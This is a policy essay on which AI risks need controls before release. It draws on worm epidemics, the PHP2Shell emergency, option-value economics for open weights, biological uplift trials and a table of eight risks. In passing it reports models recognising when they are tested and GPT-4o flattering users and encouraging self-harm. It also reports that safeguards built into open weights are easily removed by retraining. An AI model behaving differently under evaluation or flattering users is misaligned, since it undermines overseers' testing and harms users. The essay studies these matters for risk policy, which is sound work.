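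Defenders are therefore far behind attackers. If users install a patch at a steady rate and half of them have it after 55 days, 94% are still exposed after five days. These averages also predate the AI models of 2026, which can find and exploit flaws much faster.

### The worm that infected the internet in ten minutes

The self-copying computer worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth from records of internet traffic. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

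At Slammer's initial speed, one infected machine would become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, in less than two and a half minutes. The worm slowed only because its own traffic clogged the networks. The Code-Red worm, which infected about 359,000 machines in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes.

Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Blocking reduced the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet the congestion alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

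Microsoft had published a patch about six months before Slammer appeared, so the worm infected only computers that did not have it installed. The worm spread too fast for any emergency response, but routine maintenance could have prevented most of the damage.

### How fast an automatic quarantine would have to be

In the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked in *Internet Quarantine* what an automatic defence would have to achieve. They simulated a worm like Code-Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines and counted infections after 24 hours. Their reaction time includes detecting the worm, alerting every participating network and starting to block it.

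The study compared two ways to block a worm. A network can refuse all traffic from machines known to be infected, or it can recognise the worm's messages and refuse them from any machine. At Code-Red's speed, blocking infected machines kept infections below 1% only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, while blocking the messages allowed two hours. Message blocking allows more time because it works against every copy of the worm at once, whereas a list of infected machines gives each newly infected machine another 20 minutes to spread the worm before it is listed.

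For a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, the networks had to react within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10% by blocking machines, or within 18 minutes by blocking messages. For a worm a hundred times as fast, they had to react within 2 minutes even when blocking messages.

Those results assume that every network takes part. The researchers also simulated partial participation against a worm spreading at Code-Red's original speed, with a two-hour reaction time and message blocking.

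| Who blocks the worm | Machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Below 1% |
| The 40 largest internet providers | Below 5% |
| The 20 largest internet providers | A minority |
| Customer networks in 75% of the internet's component networks | Over 25% |

A few large providers contained the worm better than many small networks did because most traffic passes through them. But when the worm was ten times faster, the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, and the worm spread through the rest. Similarly, even a fast response cannot contain an epidemic if it misses too many cases.

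Chance makes a worm harder to contain. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but the share could reach 80% in an unlucky run. A defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly, so the researchers judged each design by how well it contained the worm in 95% of runs.

Automatic blocking can also cut off innocent users. Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise, and little important traffic resembled it. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had looked like ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

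A gentler measure limits how quickly each computer can contact new machines. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that such a limit, if everyone adopted it, could slow a worm by up to ten times without inconveniencing ordinary users much. Slowed that much, Slammer would have needed more than 20 minutes to reach 75,000 machines. People still could not have responded in time, but an automatic quarantine might have. Manufacturers have to build in the limit before they sell the computer, because nobody could add it during an outbreak.

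The study's exact thresholds apply to the internet of 2001, and automatic updates and built-in firewalls have since removed many easy targets. But the study's warning about slow patching still holds. After Code-Red, it took 16 days to patch most of the vulnerable machines, and thousands were still unpatched six weeks later.

### NotPetya and who paid for it

NotPetya shows how much damage a fast worm can do when its makers intend it. It began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached. Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It then spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. By his count, it cost the drug maker Merck $870 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. The White House estimated total damage at more than $10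 billion.

Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw three months earlier. Installing it did not always protect a computer, because the worm could enter a company's network through one unpatched machine and spread to patched ones, including those in other offices.

The victims had almost nobody to sue. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and American prosecutors charged six of its intelligence officers in 2020, but Russia doesn't hand over its officers for trial. Foreign states are also generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The threat of damages could not have deterred an attacker with these protections.

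Software makers are easier to find than attackers, but their licence terms usually exclude liability for lost business or cap it at the price of the product. Free software normally comes with no warranty. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but businesses, which bore most of NotPetya's cost, can't claim under them.

That left insurance, and Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under policies that covered damage from almost any cause. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision published in January 2022, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The courts reasoned that the exclusion concerned military action and did not clearly apply to a cyberattack on a company that had no part in a conflict. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case. The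 food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich over a $100 million claim and settled in 2022.

Some NotPetya victims got money after five to seven years. Insurers then moved to avoid paying for similar attacks. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging attacks by states. This is a problem for Weil's proposal to require AI developers to carry insurance. If insurers apply similar exclusions to AI, the policies won't cover some of the worst cases, and premiums will give developers no reason to prevent them.

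Liability is more useful against companies that hold other people's data and neglect to patch. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax failed to install a patch available since March, and intruders took the personal details of about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. That is only about $4 per victim, but enough to make other large companies take patching seriously.

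### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles, to about 1,400 of this year's 100,000. Because the share is low, defenders could prevent most attacks by fixing a small number of flaws, but they have to guess which ones. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw, so the figure for 2026 could still rise.

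Repairs depend on who maintains the software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller projects can't keep up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so only about 4% had a fix. Some of the rest were presumably recent, and some may turn out not to matter.

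Even a false alarm takes a maintainer's time. The security team for the programming language PHP published 15 confirmed flaws between July and late October, and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. AI helps them sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

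Attackers can use the same tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which covers tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. Both models used original security research to take it over without help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

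The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The result is good evidence of what these models can do if someone steals them or gets around their safeguards. It doesn't show how they would fare against a security team that detected and resisted them, which is what matters for response time. But few small businesses have such a team, and at $168 an attacker could afford to try thousands of these businesses.

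### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers had to fix two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. If attackers with AI can act faster than any response, these flaws were a likely place to see it happen.

The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, gives the history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024. Nobody knew then how to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team needed consensus but could not reach it, so work stalled for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

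| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem |
| 17 October | Amazon detects an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Word of the flaws leaks, and PHP announces a release for the next day |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the patches |
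| 26 October | Researchers have confirmed successful attacks only on decoy servers |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations package for users, so a fix normally takes a while to reach servers. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how the PHP team shortened that wait. The team gave the patch to the main distributors in advance, on condition that they kept it secret until release day. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted large hosting companies. Firms such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites, prepared rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. These filters serve much the same purpose as the message blocking in the quarantine study, and they also rely on a few companies that handle a large share of traffic.

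Near the end of the embargo, a forum user who didn't know about the restrictions revealed the news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard, one of the distributors, then published patched software more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. An early patch protects one company's customers, but attackers can study it while everyone else is still exposed.

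PHP released its patches a day early, and European governments began taking servers offline, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Nobody had reported widespread exploitation, though a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets.

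Later reports were worse, though still far from catastrophic. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after striking targets in four countries. Early claims of this kind can be wrong, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks had already withdrawn one about a European government agency. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of PHP's seven November patches completed an October fix that had left part of the problem in place. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack, so installing the October patch was not enough.

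### Why the worst didn't happen

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle that, because we would expect it either if the danger was exaggerated or if the danger was real and the response worked.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits coordination, because the largest hosting companies had fixes before the public did, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, which held back most attackers. Some evidence suggests the difficulty would not have lasted. SC Media UK reports that the head of the security firm Trail of Bits claimed his company had built a reliable attack on normally configured servers. The company kept the attack private, but criminals with similar skills would not have, and many servers were still unpatched at the end of October.

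The emergency is therefore evidence that a response can be fast enough, at least when it starts ten weeks before the public hears of the danger. PHP's developers published patches about a day after the leak because they had nearly finished them by then. If the leak had come in mid-August, servers would have been exposed for more than two months with no patch to install.

A worm would also have been a harder test. The attackers in October had to find and attack servers, and no one reported a program that spread by itself from each server it captured.

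### Early access for defenders

Giving distributors a patch early is an old practice. AI developers have begun to do something similar by letting people who maintain important software use a new model before everyone else. This is a control before release because it delays general access while defenders look for flaws that the model would otherwise help attackers find.

PHP's experience suggests how long the head start has to be. Calif took 12 days to find a working attack, and PHP took another 71 to publish a patch. If attackers had got equally capable tools 30 days after the audit began, they would have had them for more than seven weeks before the patch came out. With a 90-day head start, attackers would have got the tools a week after the patch, when many smaller sites had not installed it.

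Finding the flaw took less time than fixing it, so more money and staff for repairs could help as much as a longer delay. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the August reports led it to make fixing the problem its top priority. It says it could not have assigned several people to the work full time without its funding. A developer that offers early access without helping to pay for repairs may mostly add to the list of unfixed flaws, which someone could steal.

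Giving more organisations access protects more people but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 organisations and 63% with 100. It makes sense to start with the hosting companies, distributors and filtering services that protect the most users. Their competitors and smaller firms will reasonably object to waiting, which is one reason to set an end date for the restricted period.

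A head start also works only if the developer knows that its model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability may release it to everyone at once. The head start also ends early if a rival releases an equally capable model. Even so, early access is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model, and it reduces the number of flaws left for attackers to find. For models that can take over a hardened network for $168, developers should at least give the maintainers of widely used software enough time to finish their repairs.

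## Released model weights and other steps that cannot be taken back

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is irreversible because nobody can make them secret again. A software maker, by contrast, can patch a flaw after release, and most users want the patch because it protects them. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s and have shown when it is better to wait even though going ahead looks worthwhile on average.

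### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness before anyone knows how much people will later value it. An owner who regrets preserving it can still build the next year, but one who regrets building cannot get the wilderness back. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

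Preserving the land therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, because the owner keeps her choice open until she knows more. (Economists often say "quasi-option value", because "option value" already had another meaning.) The benefit exists even if she doesn't dislike risk, since waiting can improve the average outcome. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the argument applies only when the future is uncertain, the decision can't be reversed and there is a chance to learn more.

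Suppose an AI model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of a hidden danger that would do 300 units of harm. The developer can publish the weights now or after a year. It can also host the model, letting people use it over the internet while it runs on computers the developer controls.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
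| Publish the weights now | 100 | 100 − 300 = −200 | 70 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish anyway | 90 | 90 − 300 = −210 | 60 |
| Host now, withdraw after a year if dangerous | 100 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 88 |

Publishing now is worth 70, so a simple cost-benefit comparison would favour it. Waiting gives up a year of benefits but is worth 81, because the developer never publishes the dangerous model. If the developer learned nothing in that year, waiting would be worth only 60, so the option value is 21, the difference between the two. Subtracting the 10 lost to the delay leaves the developer 11 better off than publishing now. An American judge would probably refuse an injunction against this release, since a 10% chance does not make harm likely.

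Waiting is better than publishing now if the chance of danger is above about 4.8%. If the possible harm were 3,000 instead of 300, that threshold would fall to about 0.34%. Testing doesn't have to be perfect to justify the delay. In the original example, a year of testing is worthwhile if it would find an existing danger at least 48% of the time, assuming no false alarms.

Hosting is the best option because the developer gets the first year's benefits and can still withdraw the model. Its value of 88 depends on keeping losses before withdrawal to 30. If those losses exceeded 100, waiting would be better. If the full harm of 300 occurred on the first day, withdrawing the model would prevent none of it.

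Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is often false for AI. Some dangers appear only when many people use a model, so a developer that withholds it from everyone for a year may learn little and end up closer to 60 than to 81. Hosting the model lets the developer learn from real use.

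### Why nobody can recall open weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

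A developer can delete released weights from its own website, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove their copies. Bengio and colleagues note that removal is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But anyone who has saved the weights can keep using and sharing them.

The developer can also publish a corrected version, but only people who want the correction will install it. Someone who uses the model to write malicious code has good reason to keep the uncorrected version.

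Open weights also make harm harder to detect. A company that hosts a model can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for worrying biological research, and it blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If those scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen their requests. Developers can supply separate filters with open weights, but users can switch them off.

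A developer can't completely undo the release of a hosted model. Withdrawing the model doesn't erase the answers people have already saved, and a thief who copied the weights could publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Hosting a model therefore preserves the option to withdraw it only if the developer also keeps the weights secure.

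### How long built-in safeguards last

Developers have tried to build safeguards into the weights, so that the safeguards survive when someone modifies the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* and found that the safeguards failed in all of them. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of new defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but that the best lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

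Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than adding defences after training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which had learned little about biological threats, withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues describe this approach as ten times more effective.

Filtering training data doesn't work equally well for every danger. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does little to make the model refuse harmful requests more durably. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may also be a poor way to prevent hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it if someone supplies it.

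Even the improved figures may offer little protection. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards promising but early-stage. For now, a developer should assume that determined users will remove the safeguards, and should test what the model can do without them before deciding whether to publish its weights.

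Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release against deliberate retraining for harm. OpenAI said the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high risk.

### Dangerous biological knowledge

Dangerous biological knowledge cannot be taken back once it is disclosed, and the harm it enables can spread by itself. If an AI system helped someone start an outbreak, withdrawing the system immediately would not slow the disease. Health workers would have to contain it, and their success would depend on its reproduction number and the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms appear.

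Liability would add little protection, because no developer could pay for a pandemic and a court might never learn which model had helped.

To make a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, which gives other people chances to intervene. Bengio and colleagues list measures including screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking customers' identities, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. These can still help after a dangerous model becomes public, and they protect against attackers who learned from books or coworkers.

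### How much AI helps novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

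In the AI group, four people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The results are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. AI users did get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

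One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that part of the failure instead came from choices that people make before any manual work begins, and that the models had often given bad advice about those choices. They reread the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

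The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice would not necessarily have given everyone a 41% chance. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no dramatic advantage in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence about current models.

AI helps novices more with work on a computer than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this a 4.16-fold improvement, which appears to be a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that the effect may depend on how much the user already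 knows.

Earlier studies were mostly small or found little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial of 100 people, which found that GPT-4 helped at most mildly, and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants. A later trial reported a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. The studies used different tasks, so they don't establish a trend, but the larger effects come from newer models.

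Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' inexperience, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and base their argument on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The low completion rates in the trial by Hong and colleagues suggest that even basic skills are hard to learn alone in eight weeks, but an attacker could take longer and could start with some training.

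The option-value argument applies well here because nobody knows how much current models help, the harm would be irreversible, and a trial can provide useful information within months. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. For such a trial to inform a decision about a particular model, the developer would have to start it before release and wait for the result.

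### The case for open models

The benefits of openness are also large, and some are hard to get any other way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has little commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness and chose favourable examples, but the examples show what people can do when they don't have to rent a model from a distant company.

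Open weights let hospitals and law firms adapt a model without sending confidential records to anyone else. They also let more researchers look for flaws. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Wide access also gives more people power over an important technology.

Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. A control that applied only to models with serious biological or hacking abilities would not affect a phone app that recognises leaf disease. Safety research is a harder case because researchers want to study the models that pose the greatest risk.

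Openness can change the numbers in the earlier example without justifying immediate publication. Suppose the model brings benefits of 12 a year as open weights, but still 10 a year when hosted. Publishing it now is worth 120 − 30 = 90, slightly more than the 88 from hosting it throughout. But the developer could host it for a year and then publish the weights if they proved safe:

0.9 × (10 + 9 × 12) + 0.1 × (10 − 30) ≈ 104

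This assumes that a year of hosting would reveal the danger, but a danger that appears only after someone modifies the weights could stay hidden. Casper and colleagues suggest giving access in stages. A developer could, for example, let people retrain a hosted copy and watch what they do with it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

### Risk added to what is already public

Defenders of open release often argue that a new model matters only if it adds to the danger from what people can already download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this standard, called marginal risk, to compare Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored highest at 61%, but four others came within a percentage point. All 13 beat the reference score of 31% for human experts. Keeping Beam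 private would therefore have denied an attacker little of the knowledge this test measures.

Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

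The trial doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure how much either helped. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. That could be a fluke, but a pandemic might require only one successful attacker, so the best result in a group may matter more than the average. Reflection itself warns that the sample was small and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

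Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If the test allows each new model to be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public, ten successive releases can raise the danger by 63%, even though each model passes. Developers can prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on total risk and not publishing any model that would exceed it, even if a rival has published something almost as dangerous.

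### The lag behind closed models

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago closed models reached the scores that open ones have now. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the general lag at about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking ability alone.

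If that longer lag holds, by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model with roughly the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether defenders have enough time depends on how quickly they repair flaws.

If the audit of PHP had begun the day a new closed model was released, and an equally capable open model had followed 93 days later, users would have had only ten days to install the patch before the open model's release. If half of users install a patch within 55 days, nearly nine in ten would still have been exposed at that point. If the open model had followed after six and a half months, about a quarter would have been exposed.

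A government preparing for biological attacks can't pass a DNA-screening law, build laboratories and stockpile vaccines in three months. The lag between closed and open models also gives useful warning only if somebody tests the closed model for the relevant danger soon after it appears. General scores can mislead because an open model that is months behind overall may have caught up on one dangerous skill. For instance, Beam led the 13 open models on Reflection's pathogen test but came eighth in general molecular biology.

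### What delay can destroy

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. If an AI model would help researchers find a treatment a year sooner, delaying its release by a year can lead to deaths that a later release cannot undo. During a delay, a language may also lose its last fluent speakers before anyone builds a tool to record them.

The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible if people invest in equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Similarly, if governments delayed open models for years, hospitals and schools might build their systems around a few hosted services and find it too expensive to switch later, even if the open models proved safe.

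In the example, waiting a year was worth 11 more than publishing at once, after counting the lost year of benefits. If the delay also caused a permanent loss worth more than 11 on average, publishing at once would be better. The developer must therefore compare the size and likelihood of the irreversible losses from publishing with those from waiting. For a small medical model with no dangerous abilities, the deaths of patients during the delay could easily outweigh a remote risk. But if a model might help start a pandemic, the possible loss of life is so large that even a low probability can justify a delay.

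Hosting the model avoids much of this conflict, because researchers can use it to look for a treatment while its developer can still withdraw it. Hosting doesn't help a farmer without an internet connection or a laboratory that cannot send its data elsewhere. Developers could give some of these users a smaller model or supervised access during the delay. They should also decide in advance what they need to learn and when to review the decision, because each further year of waiting does as much harm as the first, but they may learn less from it.

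## Which AI risks need controls before release

Nobody can recall published model weights, so any test of them has to come before release. With most other AI systems, the developer can still change the model, close accounts or shut down the service after release. For these systems, a control before release is justified only if it prevents harm that these measures and the threat of having to pay damages would not.

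### A test made of four questions

1. How much harm would happen before the fastest realistic response?
2. Could anyone undo that harm or pay for it?
3. Could victims find those responsible, and could those people or companies pay?
4. Could a check before release tell dangerous systems from safe ones?

No law or regulator uses this test. It is a synthesis of the evidence so far on deterrence, spread and irreversibility.

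Speed, repair and payment together determine *L*, the loss from a dangerous system that neither a quick response nor liability would prevent or make good. Let *p* be the chance that a system is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous systems that a check catches, and *f* the share of safe systems that it wrongly blocks. *B* is the benefit lost by blocking a safe system, and *D* is the cost of the check and the delay. The check is worthwhile if:

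*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D*

Suppose 2% of systems are dangerous, each would cause a $10 billion loss, and a pre-release check catches half of them. The check saves an expected $100 million per system. If it also blocks 10% of safe systems, at a loss of $200 million each, and costs $30 million per system to run, its total expected cost is about $50 million per system, so it is worthwhile. But if the developer could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to cut the loss to $1 billion, the check would save only $10 million per system, less than it costs.

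A check that caught only 20% of dangerous systems would also cost more than it saved. But if the possible loss were $1 trillion, even this check would save an expected $4 billion. The quality of the check therefore matters most for medium-sized harms.

Some controls, such as a limit on how many messages an agent can send, apply to every agent. Such a limit can help even when no test can tell safe agents from unsafe ones, but it also inconveniences people who use safe agents.

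### Eight risks compared

| Risk | Harm before the fastest realistic response | Can anyone repair it? | Can victims find someone who can pay? | Would a check find the danger? | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Builds up over months | Partly | Yes, if they discover the bias | Yes, for a particular employer's use | Liability and audits |
| Defamation by a chatbot | Usually little | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Liability and quick correction |
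| Bad medical advice | From none to a death | Not a death or lasting injury | Yes, but the cause is hard to prove | Partly | Approval for medical products, liability and monitoring for general chatbots |
| Fraud | Often all of the money | Yes, if someone refunds it | Rarely | Rarely | Fast response by banks |
| Sexual deepfakes | Most of it | No | Rarely the user, and the developer's liability is unsettled | Yes | Control before release |
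| Cyberattack | Nearly all of it, with a fast worm | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Early access for defenders |
| Biological misuse | Possibly enough to start a pandemic | No | No | Partly | Control before release |
| Loss of control of agents | From a minor break-in to a catastrophe | Not in the worst cases | Yes, but nobody could pay for the worst cases | Unreliably | Controls from training onwards |

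Biased hiring does its harm slowly, and the employer and the software company are easy to identify. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued Workday, whose software screens job applications, and a federal judge in California let the case go ahead in 2024. Testing a general chatbot for hiring bias before release would miss much of the problem, because the bias depends on the job and the applicants. An employer can test its own setup by resubmitting old applications with only the name or age changed.

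Liability alone is too weak a control on biased hiring software because few applicants learn why they were rejected, so few sue. Regular audits would help expose bias. The EU will go further and require makers of hiring systems to assess them before sale. Nobody has good figures on how many people miss out on jobs because of biased software, and better evidence of widespread harm would strengthen the EU's case.

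A chatbot's false statement about someone often reaches only one user. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Testers can't check what a model might say about every living person, but a developer can block a particular falsehood after a complaint. Waiting for a complaint is harder to justify when a search engine shows an AI summary to millions of people. The evidence is mostly a few lawsuits, which don't show how common the problem is.

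Whether medical AI should need approval before release depends on the product. Approval makes sense for software that diagnoses cancer, because a missed tumour can be fatal and a regulator can test the software on scans with known diagnoses. General chatbots answer too many kinds of question for such a test to cover. Developers should test them on common emergencies and monitor for dangerous answers, but requiring approval for every update could cause more deaths than it prevented, since many users have no doctor to ask. This judgement about chatbots is uncertain because conversations are private and nobody counts how often bad advice injures people or good advice helps them.

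Fraudsters often disappear with the money, but banks can still refund the victims. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into sending money. The rule gives these firms a reason to respond quickly, which they can do by delaying suspicious transfers. Checking the AI model would help less, because a fraudulent email can look just like an honest one. Voice cloning is a partial exception, because a company can require proof that the speaker agreed to have their voice copied. Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data on AI-assisted fraud and sexual imagery are limited, so the size of both problems is uncertain.

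Sexual deepfakes are well suited to control before release. A tester can upload photos of consenting adults and find out in an afternoon whether a tool generates nude images of them. Removing deepfakes later does little for victims, and safeguards on popular tools would stop many casual users from making them.

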